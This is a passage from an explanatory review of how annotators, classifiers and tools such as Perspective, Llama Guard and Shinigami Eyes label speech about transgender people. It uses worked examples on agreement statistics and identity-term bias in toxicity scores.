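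Their taxonomy has three main labels. Pro-trans videos celebrate transgender life, rebut hostile claims or connect transgender rights with other causes. Anti-trans videos can get further labels for their target, such as transgender women, transgender men or nonbinary people, and for their source, which may be right-wing, radical feminist or transgender. The neutral label is only for videos that have nothing to do with transgender people, so a balanced news report about a sports ban must count as pro-trans or anti-trans. Leitner and colleagues defend this by arguing that even-handed treatment can give equal standing to views that do very different amounts of harm. People who reject that argument would dispute many of the labels.

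The team labelled 300 videos, 100 with only pro-trans hashtags, 100 with only anti-trans hashtags and 100 with both. The methods section describes the labellers as two of the project's own researchers, both from the transgender and nonbinary community, although the abstract mentions hired experts. One researcher labelled all 300 and the other checked 50. Their agreement was fairly high for this kind of work, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

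Of the 300 videos, 200 had an anti-trans hashtag, but only 52 were anti-trans. Hashtags are evidently a poor guide to stance. People use their opponents' hashtags to reply to those opponents, and some hashtags have unrelated uses. For example, the researchers had to filter out dog-grooming videos tagged "#groomer".

Leitner and colleagues used LLaMA 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, as the classifier. They gave it the written description and a transcript of the sound, but not the pictures. They tested it with instructions alone, then added similar labelled examples to each request, and finally added definitions from their codebook.

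| Version | Accuracy | Anti-trans precision | Anti-trans recall | Pro-trans recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 47% | 43% | 62% | 28% |
| With examples | 61% | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| With examples and codebook | 67% | 37% | 67% | 76% |

The first version was right less often than if it had called every video pro-trans, which would have been correct 53% of the time. Adding examples and definitions helped mainly with pro-trans videos, especially those of people enjoying being transgender. It did not make the anti-trans label more trustworthy. The final version found about 35 of the 52 anti-trans videos and wrongly labeled about 60 others anti-trans. The improvement is also somewhat uncertain because the paper doesn't describe keeping the example videos out of the test, so the model may have received some test videos with the correct labels attached.

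Leitner and colleagues then used this final version to label users in two networks, one of replies and tags and one of videos made in response to other videos. Anti-trans users outnumbered pro-trans users by about 5 to 1 in the first and 2.5 to 1 in the second. Pro-trans users were isolated or in tight clusters. The team also measured assortativity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when users mostly interact with people who have a different label. It was between −0.49 and −0.79, depending on the type of interaction. The team concludes that anti-trans users spend more effort attacking pro-trans users than talking among themselves.

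Those network results depend on a classifier whose anti-trans labels were wrong more often than right, so the 5 to 1 ratio could be far off. The negative scores could also come from rebuttals, which made up about a sixth of the labelled sample, because a transgender creator who rebuts a hostile video also creates a link between the two sides. The networks do suggest plenty of contact between the sides, but the measure ignores who approached whom, so it can't show who was attacking.

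### Measuring agreement

Agreement figures such as the kappa of 0.64 correct for luck. Two people who both leave almost every post up will agree most of the time even if they never look at the posts. Krippendorff's alpha makes the correction by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if somebody shuffled all the labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

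Suppose that two people each decide whether to report ten posts. In both cases below they agree on eight.

| | Few posts reported | Half reported |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "report" | 1 | 4 |
| Both say "leave up" | 7 | 4 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Alpha | 0.41 | 0.62 |

In the first case, the two people produce 20 labels, 4 of them "report" and 16 "leave up". The chance that two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ is (2 × 4 × 16) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.34. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.34, about 0.41. The second case has the same 80% agreement but a higher alpha, because less agreement would be expected by chance.

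With more than two labellers, the calculation uses every pair of labels on the same post and skips missing labels. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa does so for larger groups. None of these measures can show why people disagreed, which may be because they hold different values or because the question was confusing.

### When the labellers belong to the insulted group

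A common remedy for bad labels is to ask people from the group a post is about. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such people agree about reclaimed slurs. They chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target gay people, Black people and women respectively. None is specifically a slur against transgender people, though some interviewees said people use the anti-gay one against anyone queer or transgender.

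The posts came from X and from older research collections. The researchers picked posts that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored as clearly an identity attack or clearly not one, so the sample leaves out posts with borderline scores.

Twenty-one people completed the task. They were recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in the field, and each labelled posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to. Six people labelled posts with the anti-Black slur, but Chance and colleagues give conflicting counts for the other two slurs. In one place they report nine people for the anti-gay slur and six for the misogynist one, and in another they report the reverse. The second version is probably right, because their tally of missing answers is out of 3,600 for the anti-gay slur and 5,400 for the misogynist one. Each person was asked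 six compulsory questions about each of 100 posts, so those totals correspond to six people and nine people.

The labellers got no training. For each post they said whether the use was derogatory, what kind of reclamation it might be, whom it targeted and in what context. They also said whether they would want software to report the post as hate speech, first assuming the writer belonged to the group and then assuming the writer did not.

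| Krippendorff's alpha | Anti-gay slur | Anti-Black slur | Misogynist slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the writer is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the writer is out-group? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

These figures are very low, given that the researchers treat 0.80 as high. They argue that the disagreement is a real feature of how communities understand these words, not noise. That is probably partly true, but some of the disagreement came from the task. Some posts used the anti-gay slur to mean a cigarette, as in British slang, or the misogynist one to mean an actual dog. Labellers also struggled to imagine some posts as reclaimed uses of a slur. The alpha of −0.06 doesn't necessarily mean that Black labellers were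 divided over outsiders using the anti-Black slur. If nearly all of them wanted nearly all such posts reported, alpha could be close to zero despite high agreement, for the same reason that it fell in the left-hand column of the ten-post example.

Seven labellers also gave interviews. One, a transgender person, did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. They still met the study's definition of in-group, so "LGBTQIA+" is evidently too broad a category for finding people with a claim to a particular slur.

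The researchers then compared the labels with Perspective's identity attack scores. For each post, they measured the distance between the score and the share of labellers who would report the post, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Average gap from Perspective | Anti-gay slur | Anti-Black slur | Misogynist slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing an in-group writer | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Supposing an out-group writer | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

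Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective scores posts as if their writers were outsiders. Their results strongly support this for the anti-Black slur but not for the anti-gay one, where Perspective matched people's judgements about equally badly whether or not the writer was an outsider. Some of the mismatch may also come from a difference in scale, because a Perspective score of 0.7 was not meant to predict that 70% of people would report a post.

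The mistakes are clearer in individual posts. Perspective scored a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once 0.70 higher than the share of labellers who would report it if an in-group member had written it. The difference was 0.62 for a post that strung together several slurs, including one against transgender people, to ridicule those who use them. Most of the labellers recognised the second post as counter-speech.

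### Party and LGBTQ+ identity

Labellers' politics matter too. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher and colleagues recruited 375 people, 98 of whom identified as LGBTQ+, to label 3,750 YouTube comments on news videos from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment.

Democrats and independents agreed with each other most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. Republicans agreed less with both Democrats (0.41) and independents (0.40). Kappa between LGBTQ+ raters and everyone else was 0.45. Pofcher and colleagues take this to mean that politics affected the labels more than sexual orientation did.

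The evidence for that is fairly weak. The differences are small, and because only one person from each party labelled each comment, we can't tell whether two Republicans would have agreed with each other any better. The study also groups transgender people with gay, lesbian and bisexual people, so if transgender people see these comments differently, the average could easily hide it.

The researchers next trained three copies of Llama 3, each on one political group's labels, and ran them on 150,000 new comments. Agreement between the Democratic and independent models had a kappa of 0.67, while the Republican model's agreement with each of them had a kappa of 0.57. One comment argued that transphobia was nothing to be ashamed of, and the Republican model labeled it positive while the other two labeled it negative. The labels were reversed for a comment that attacked the ban on transgender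 people in the US military. Pofcher and colleagues chose these comments as illustrations and don't report how often the Republican model gave comments about transgender people the opposite label from the other two.

Politics may not explain every odd label either. A Republican rater gave a negative label to a comment that thanked someone for their story and said it showed "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The rater may have disliked the message, judged the comment's gloomy mood, or taken "treatment" to mean medical treatment. A model trained on that label would learn the mistake whatever its cause.

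### What a majority vote throws away

For their main model, Pofcher and colleagues used the label chosen by at least two of the three raters. They dropped 11.3% of the comments because all three raters chose different labels. These were probably among the hardest comments, and the model was not trained on them. Majority voting also tends to favour groups that think alike. Since Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans, a Republican was more likely to be outvoted. On a panel with one transgender member, that member could also be outvoted when no one else recognises an insult.

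The alternative is to keep the different labels people give a post. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can publish every person's labels, train a model to predict each labeller's answers separately, or train it to predict what share of people would choose each label. The paper also cites work showing that people's earlier judgements predict their labels much better than demographic details do.

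Keeping the spread of labels preserves information that a majority vote discards, but it doesn't settle what to do with a post. Suppose ten people label a comment, and only the three transgender people among them would remove it. By majority vote, the comment is labeled harmless. A model that keeps the spread outputs 30%, and the platform still has to decide whether that is enough to remove the comment. If the panel had included one transgender person instead of three, the figure might have been 10% without anyone changing their mind.

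The spread also depends on how researchers run the task. Munir and colleagues had 104 people rate 30 ambiguous synthetic posts about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality, none of which contained slurs or open calls for harm. Before labelling, some participants read a short scenario and talked to a chatbot about their own experience. The chatbot turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could consult while labelling. These participants gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%. They also agreed with each other less, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11.

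Recruiting people with relevant experience did not by itself detectably change the harm ratings. Munir and colleagues think that experience affects labels mainly when people are reminded of it. They acknowledge that participants may instead have guessed what the researchers wanted, but they think the fall in agreement is evidence against this. Only 24 participants labelled the posts on gender and sexuality, so the result for that topic is tentative. Still, if a five-turn chat can change the ratings this much, labels are not a fixed record of what a community thinks.

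### Labelling people instead of posts

Shinigami Eyes, a browser extension, labels the stance of whole accounts. It colours the names of people and pages green if they are trans-friendly and red if they are anti-trans, on sites including Bluesky, Reddit, Facebook and YouTube. Its creator, who is transgender, built the first list with a mix of hand labelling and machine learning. Users can mark more accounts, but other people see those labels only after checks that include human review.

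Shinigami Eyes has labelling guidelines much like those of a research project. Talk of "protecting women's spaces" is enough for a red label, which many gender-critical feminists therefore receive, but being conservative or worrying about free speech is not. Labellers should assume good faith when somebody uses an outdated term. A green label requires open support for transgender people specifically, so condemning a murder or being transgender oneself doesn't qualify. Unlike *Hope vs. Hate*, Shinigami Eyes counts helicopter jokes towards a red label only in an anti-trans context, because clumsy allies tell them too.

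The extension stores its labels in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can test whether a name is on a list without containing the list itself. A formula turns each listed name into a few positions in a long row of zeros, and the program changes those positions to ones. When the program checks a new name, any zero in that name's positions means the name is not on the list. If all are ones, the name is probably on the list, but other names may have filled those positions. An account that nobody has marked can therefore turn red, although the creator says this should be very rare.

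Human mistakes are probably a bigger problem. The fan-run encyclopedia entry *Shinigami Eyes*, on Fanlore, reports that some accounts are mistakenly marked red, the label for anti-trans, and that some transgender users think the tool takes sides in their community's internal disputes. One long-time user in BrowserTotal's *Reviews for Shinigami Eyes* still finds the tool useful for public figures and news outlets but thinks the kinds of queer users marked anti-trans have completely changed.

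User ratings are a poor guide to the accuracy of *Shinigami Eyes* because people may be rating the politics. In May 2026, its Mozilla page listed 36,774 Firefox users and an average of 2.5 stars. Of the 1,384 reviews, 828 gave it one star and 461 gave it five. Its Chrome Web Store page listed 60,000 users in 2025 and an average of 3.9 stars.

The privacy objection is more serious. Electronic Frontier Norway, a digital-rights group, reported the extension to the Norwegian data protection authority in 2021. EDRi's *Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN) reports "Shinigami Eyes" to the Norwegian DPA* explains that European law generally forbids registering people's political or philosophical views, and the group argued that a red or green label does this. It had examined the extension's code and found that users' labels went to an Amazon server in the United States. Nobody knew who ran the service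 or how to get off the list. The group also warned that the labels could endanger transgender people, because a harasser could install the extension and use the green names to find targets.

Norway's data protection authority banned the browser extension Shinigami Eyes on 14 June 2022, according to EDPB's *Norwegian Supervisory Authority decides to ban Shinigami Eyes in Norway* (2022). MLex's *Browser extension Shinigami Eyes banned by Norwegian data watchdog* (2022) reports that the authority found the extension had no legal basis for processing personal data and gave users too little information about the processing. WDI Norge, a gender-critical group that wanted the ban, complained in 4W's *Internet App Targeting Women Banned in Norway* that the authority had accepted the extension's purpose as legitimate, which the group described as approving the surveillance of women.

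The creator defends that purpose by arguing that transgender people can easily guess what the people behind an openly conservative page think of them, but have much more trouble with feminist, lesbian or atheist groups that seem friendly on other subjects. A user in MetaFilter's *Shinigami Eyes* (2021) discussion preferred the extension to shared block lists, which they found too opaque. The extension also removes nothing, so a user who doubts a red label can open the account and read it. But a Bloom filter stores no reasons, so that user has to search the account's old posts for whatever led somebody to mark it.

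## Why words for transgender people raise toxicity scores

Even if labellers judged every post correctly, a classifier trained on their labels could score harmless posts about transgender people too high. People write a lot of abuse about transgender people, so the word "transgender" is more common in toxic comments than in ordinary ones. A model trained on those comments can treat the word itself as evidence of abuse.

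### How a neutral word becomes evidence

Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are toxic. A very simple classifier compares how often each word appears in the toxic comments and in the rest.

| Word | Toxic comments with the word | Other comments with the word | Ratio of the two shares | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "transgender" | 60 (0.6%) | 90 (0.1%) | 6 | +1.79 |
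| "lesbian" | 80 (0.8%) | 180 (0.2%) | 4 | +1.39 |
| "sister" | 100 (1%) | 900 (1%) | 1 | 0 |

The classifier starts from the log-odds that any comment is toxic, which is ln(10,000 ÷ 90,000), or −2.20. For each word in the sentence, it adds the figure in the table's last column. It then converts the total, x, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). In this example, words outside the table add nothing.

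| Sentence | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister is tall." | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| "My sister is transgender." | −2.20 + 1.79 = −0.41 | 0.40 |
| "My transgender sister is a lesbian." | −2.20 + 1.79 + 1.39 = 0.98 | 0.73 |

The third sentence would be flagged at a threshold of 0.7, though it insults nobody.

"Transgender" counts as evidence of abuse here because it is relatively more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, even though most of the comments containing it are harmless. The score of 0.40 is right on average for comments that mention transgender people, since 60 of the 150 training comments with the word were toxic, but it is badly wrong for this comment. Someone who often mentions being transgender will therefore get higher scores because of abuse that other people wrote.

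Adding about 450 harmless comments containing "transgender" would fix the problem in this toy classifier. The word would then be equally common in both groups, so its log-odds would drop to zero and "My sister is transgender" would score 0.10.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, made this diagnosis and tried this remedy on a real classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They had noticed that early models gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained the models on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles.

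"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "transgender", the figures were 0.04% and 0.02%. That is roughly 26 comments containing the word, about five of them toxic if the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set. So a handful of comments may have determined how the model scored the word.

These models were neural networks, which can take context into account instead of just adding up words. But as Dixon and colleagues explain, training doesn't push a network to distinguish harmless uses of a word from hostile ones if the data includes too few harmless examples.

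They therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected identity terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the additions by length as well as by identity term. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times to average out chance differences.

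The test used 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. The researchers made them by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". For each term they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

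They did the same for false negatives. They also measured AUC (area under the curve) on ordinary comments to check that the remedy had not damaged the classifier. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Sum of false positive gaps | Sum of false negative gaps | AUC on ordinary comments |
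|---|---|---|---|
| Talk-page comments only | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With identity-term passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The added passages cut the false positive gaps by 29% with almost no loss in overall quality. Gaps between 0 and 1 for 50 terms can't add up to the original total of 74, so the totals probably combine all ten training runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, a real improvement that still left most of the gap in place.

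The remedy also requires someone to list the affected words in advance, so it doesn't help with terms missing from the list. Encyclopedia prose is not much like the way transgender people talk to their friends, so a model might learn that "transgender" is harmless in a biography and still score a joke containing the word too high.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased score from an unfair result, since the result depends on how a site uses the score. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it will wrongly delete more comments from people who write "gay". If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will be published sooner than others.

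### Measuring each kind of error

A single AUC can hide this bias because a classifier may rank comments about transgender people perfectly among themselves but score all of them too high compared with other comments. To address this, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), also at Jigsaw, calculate AUC three times in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, using different combinations of comments about a group (the subgroup) and all other comments (the background).

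In this invented example, the harmless comments about transgender people score 0.3 and 0.6, and the toxic ones 0.8 and 0.95. Among the background comments, the harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.2, and the toxic ones 0.5 and 0.9.

| Measure | Comments compared | Error that a low value reveals | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Harmless and toxic comments about the group | The classifier can't tell abuse from harmless speech about this group | 4 of 4 pairs in the right order = 1.00 |
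| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Harmless comments about the group, toxic comments about other things | False positives for the group | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Toxic comments about the group, harmless comments about other things | False negatives for the group | 4 of 4 = 1.00 |

The problem shows up only in the BPSN figure. The harmless comment scores 0.6 and the toxic background comment scores 0.5, so any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment also flags the harmless one.

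Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to Perspective's first version and to its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added-data remedy. On the artificial sentences, the BPSN results for selected terms were:

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| "gay" | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "lesbian" | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| "transgender" | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| "trans" | 0.99 | 1.00 |

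In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about something else more than half the time. The problem was never as severe for "transgender", and by the sixth version it was nearly gone on this measure. But on another measure, harmless sentences with "transgender" still scored higher than harmless background sentences about 82% of the time, down from 91%. The word still raised scores, but rarely by enough to push a harmless sentence above a toxic one.

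Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments from online forums and asked crowd workers which identities 450,000 of them mentioned. Raters labeled 21.3% of the 2,499 comments that mentioned transgender people as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. In the toy classifier, those shares would give the topic a log-odds of about +1.1. The share was slightly higher for comments that mentioned heterosexual people, at 22.8%, so arguments about sex and gender probably account for part of the difference from all comments.

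Across the identities tested, both versions were more biased on the real comments than on the artificial sentences. The remedy had mainly targeted short comments, and results on those improved. Results changed much less when longer comments were included.

### Swapping one group's name for another

A direct way to test how a word affects a sentence's toxicity score is to change only that word. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

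Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short cases for testing hate speech classifiers. They chose the cases after interviewing 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate, and defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Many cases come in seven versions that differ only in the group named, and one of those groups is transgender people. In December 2020 and January 2021, the researchers tested two models built on the language model BERT and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5.

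| Share classified correctly | BERT, first training set | BERT, second training set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 421 template cases naming transgender people | 69% | 69% | 81% | 26% |
| Neutral statements, all groups ("We are a group of …") | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Positive statements, all groups ("I love …") | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |
| Negated hate, all groups ("No … deserves to die") | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |

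Perspective wrongly flagged nearly half of the friendly statements and almost every sentence against violence. SiftNinja got the harmless cases right mostly because it flagged almost nothing, and it flagged only 9% of the hateful ones.

Perspective's accuracy was between 80% and 81% for all seven groups, but this doesn't show that it treated them equally, because accuracy counts missed hate and wrongly flagged harmless posts together. A model that scores one group's sentences too high will catch more hate and also flag more harmless posts, so its overall accuracy may hardly change.

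In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) used 333 HateCheck templates to compare each group's score with the median for the same sentence across all seven groups. Every model they tested, including Perspective and Llama Guard 3, scored sentences naming gay people, Black people or Muslims too high and sentences naming women or disabled people too low.

The direction of the bias for transgender people seems to have varied between models. When Jin and colleagues corrected each model by subtracting its average bias for a group, Perspective's recall on hate against transgender people fell from 85% to 82%, so its scores for that group must have been somewhat too high. The same correction raised the recall of HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums, from 78% to 82%, so its scores had been too low.

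On more realistic sentences about transgender people, written by a language model, Perspective's precision was 99%. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%. Precision would probably be lower on a normal feed, but the result suggests that naming transgender people was no longer a major cause of false positives in these systems. ToxDect, a model built to reduce bias, did worst, with a precision of 87% and a recall of 35%.

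Swap tests on recent language models also show a smaller effect, at least for missed hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), changing only the group's name reversed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful HateCheck templates for the model Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Only hate against women was missed clearly more often than the same sentences about other groups. Group names evidently still affect some models, but these figures don't measure how often models flag harmless posts about transgender people.

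### Harmless comments that moderation services flag

Real comments are messier than templates. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) ran about 568,000 texts through five services: Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Claude with a sample moderation prompt published by Anthropic.

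The texts came from seven sources. Four were sets of short texts that people had labelled for toxicity, hate or offensiveness: Jigsaw's forum comments, the template sentences from the Wikipedia experiment, posts from a white supremacist forum, and tweets. The other three were a test set from OpenAI and two new collections of film plots and television synopses. Proebsting and colleagues treated any plot or synopsis with an age rating suitable for teenagers as harmless.

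Their measure of speech suppression uses only harmless texts:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means a service wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as usual. For services that return scores, the value is the median score of harmless texts about the group divided by the median for all harmless texts. The table gives results for the four sources of short texts.

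| Service | LGBT | Straight | Most affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58 | 1.24 | LGBT, 1.58 |
| Google Cloud (scores) | 0.70 | 0.67 | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 |
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.35 | 1.01 | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 1.42 | 1.02 | White people, 2.33 |
| Claude (flags) | 0.92 | 0.65 | White people, 1.97 |

OpenAI and Llama Guard each wrongly flagged about 20% of all harmless short texts, but OpenAI flagged about 27% of the harmless LGBT texts and Llama Guard about 28%. After Proebsting and colleagues adjusted for text length, slurs and other identities mentioned, an LGBT text still had about 1.7 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI and twice the odds of being wrongly flagged by Llama Guard. They found no clear effect for Claude.

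OpenAI's service also returns scores, and the LGBT figure for those scores was only 0.68. The typical harmless LGBT text therefore scored lower than usual. An unusually large share of such texts still crossed the threshold, so an audit that compared only typical scores would have missed the problem.

The pattern was less consistent for the longer texts, where OpenAI's figure was 1.64 for LGBT texts and 1.98 for straight ones, with wide margins of error. Several services tended to flag both kinds of text for sexual content.

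The audit is only indirect evidence about transgender people because it counts them within the LGBT group. Comments about them probably make up about a fifth of the LGBT comments in the largest source, based on Borkan and colleagues' count for the same forum comments. If "transgender" caused fewer errors than "gay", as it did in the older Perspective tests, the combined figure could overstate the problem for transgender people. The figure could also understate the problem if the services have more trouble with current arguments over transgender rights.

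The template sentences help to separate the effect of a word from the effect of the text around it. On those alone, the LGBT figure of 3.59 for OpenAI's flags reflects only 79 wrongful flags among about 7,400 harmless LGBT sentences, or roughly 1%. In the full set of short texts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 27% of harmless LGBT texts, so the word alone explains little of that higher rate.

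Politics may explain more of it. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 short texts that OpenAI had wrongly flagged and found that 42 concerned politics. The number was 35 for Claude and only 6 for Perspective. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that political themes were most strongly associated with language models' false alarms about toxicity, and that the more advanced GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes. Harmless posts about transgender people are often political, so classifiers may flag them for their subject even where the word "transgender" no longer matters much.

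### Users with non-binary pronouns

The tests so far concern posts about a group. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2023) examined whether classifiers give higher scores to posts by a group's members, whatever they write about. It used the pronouns in Twitter profiles to identify non-binary people, who are neither men nor women, or not exclusively either. Pronouns are an imperfect guide to who is non-binary, and not all non-binary people call themselves transgender.

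The researchers sampled 4,051 users in eight pronoun groups from a collection of tweets about Covid-19, then gathered up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user, about 3.9 million in all. They scored the tweets with the version of Detoxify meant to reduce identity bias and called a tweet highly toxic if it scored above 0.9. The table shows the two groups with binary pronouns and two of the smallest groups, which use "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

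| Pronouns | Highly toxic tweets | Tweets with profanity | Median likes per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2.4% | 17.1% | 2.43 |
| he | 2.8% | 17.1% | 2.51 |
| they/xe | 5.1% | 13.9% | 1.21 |
| he/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% | 1.11 |

Dorn and colleagues write that less than 1% of every group's tweets were highly toxic, but their table gives higher figures. The groups with non-binary pronouns score higher than the other groups in both the text and the table.

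Users in all the groups were about equally active, but those in the smaller groups had fewer followers and got fewer likes and retweets. This doesn't show that moderation reduced their reach, because people with fewer followers would get fewer likes anyway, and the study did not test whether toxicity scores affected how many people saw a tweet.

The users with non-binary pronouns swore less, yet their tweets scored as more toxic. Profanity still seems to be linked to the scores, although Dorn and colleagues conclude that it was not. Among he/they/xe users, about 25% of tweets with profanity were highly toxic by Detoxify's score, compared with about 3% of tweets without it. Among she/they users, the figure for tweets with profanity was only 16%, so something else in the tweets also affected the scores.

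### Bias or different word use?

Dorn and colleagues suspect dialect bias, where the classifier misclassifies the way queer people talk as hostile. This is plausible, since one tweet that scored 0.998 was a joking complaint about insects that included a swear word.

Posts by users with non-binary pronouns may also score higher because these users write more about politics, mention identity terms more often or, in some cases, are ruder. They may also get more abuse and answer it angrily. The replies they received did score higher, although those scores come from the same classifier. Jin and colleagues found that hate speech models often mistake anger or sadness about hate for hate itself, so even a fair complaint about abuse could get a high score.

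Per 1,000 tweets, Detoxify scored 24 as highly toxic for "she" users and 59 for "he/they/xe" users. Harsher tweets or a biased classifier could produce this gap, so the scores alone can't establish its cause. The most useful next step would be to have people label a sample of the tweets without knowing who wrote them. If they judged 10 of the high-scoring tweets per 1,000 harmless in each group, the extra 35 would reflect harsher tweets. If they judged 10 harmless in the first group and 45 in the second, the extra 35 would all be errors.

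The labellers would need to understand queer slang, or they could make the same mistakes as the classifier. They would also need to label some low-scoring tweets, because the classifier could miss more abuse from one group than from the other.

Researchers could then swap words in the real tweets to find the cause of the errors. If replacing "transgender" with "tall" lowers a harmless tweet's score, the identity term contributed to the error. If the score falls only when they rewrite the slang in standard English, dialect bias is more likely. Swaps don't work for every tweet, though. "Transgender people need better healthcare" still makes sense with "tall", but the same swap in "my transgender sister just changed her legal name" removes the likely reason for the name change.

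## Reclaimed slurs and joking insults read as abuse

A classifier is plainly wrong to penalise text just for containing the word "transgender", which is not an insult. Slurs are harder to classify, because many transgender and queer people use them for themselves and their friends.

### Words that change meaning with the speaker

Chance and colleagues follow the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing two ways of reclaiming a slur. Pride reclamation expresses dignity in belonging to the group, as on a banner at a march. Insular reclamation expresses closeness between members, as when a person greets an old friend with a slur. A stranger can often recognise pride reclamation from the words alone, but insular reclamation usually makes sense only to someone who knows the two people.

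Some slurs have also been reclaimed more fully than others. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, note that "queer" is now among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to offend. A common slur for lesbians remains taboo, even though a growing number of people join marches named after it.

Mock impoliteness is saying something rude, with or without a slur, in a setting that cancels the rudeness, such as between friends who both know the insult is a joke. Drag queens have a highly developed form called "reading", which *Haute couture?* (2023) describes as witty and often cutthroat mock insults aimed at fellow queens. McKinnon (2017), in *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, found that drag queens approve of these insults as a way to help each other in "building a thick skin" against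 hostility, some of which comes from other LGBT people.

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, compare this kind of speech to the habits of Diogenes, the ancient Greek philosopher who rolled in hot sand and hugged snow-covered statues to harden himself. They argue that offensiveness depends on the relationship between the people involved, so software that treats it as a fixed property of words will misjudge these exchanges.

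Díaz and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell when an insult is harmless. On a public site, a joke meant for other drag queens reaches people who know neither the performers nor the custom, which researchers call context collapse. Belonging to the same group isn't enough, because newcomers to drag can mistake a read for malice. Both people also have to recognise the insult as play and consent to it. But consent isn't enough either, since two homophobes could willingly trade anti-gay slurs. Díaz and colleagues finally accept "the verifiable absence of harm" as sufficient. Software that receives a single sentence can't verify that, though a friend of both people perhaps could.

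The comment "Take that wig off, you hideous old man" (an invented example) is a read, or joking insult, when one drag queen writes it to another after a show, but it is abuse when a stranger writes it to a transgender woman. A classifier that receives only the text must give both comments the same score, so the platform will misjudge one of them whatever threshold it chooses.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

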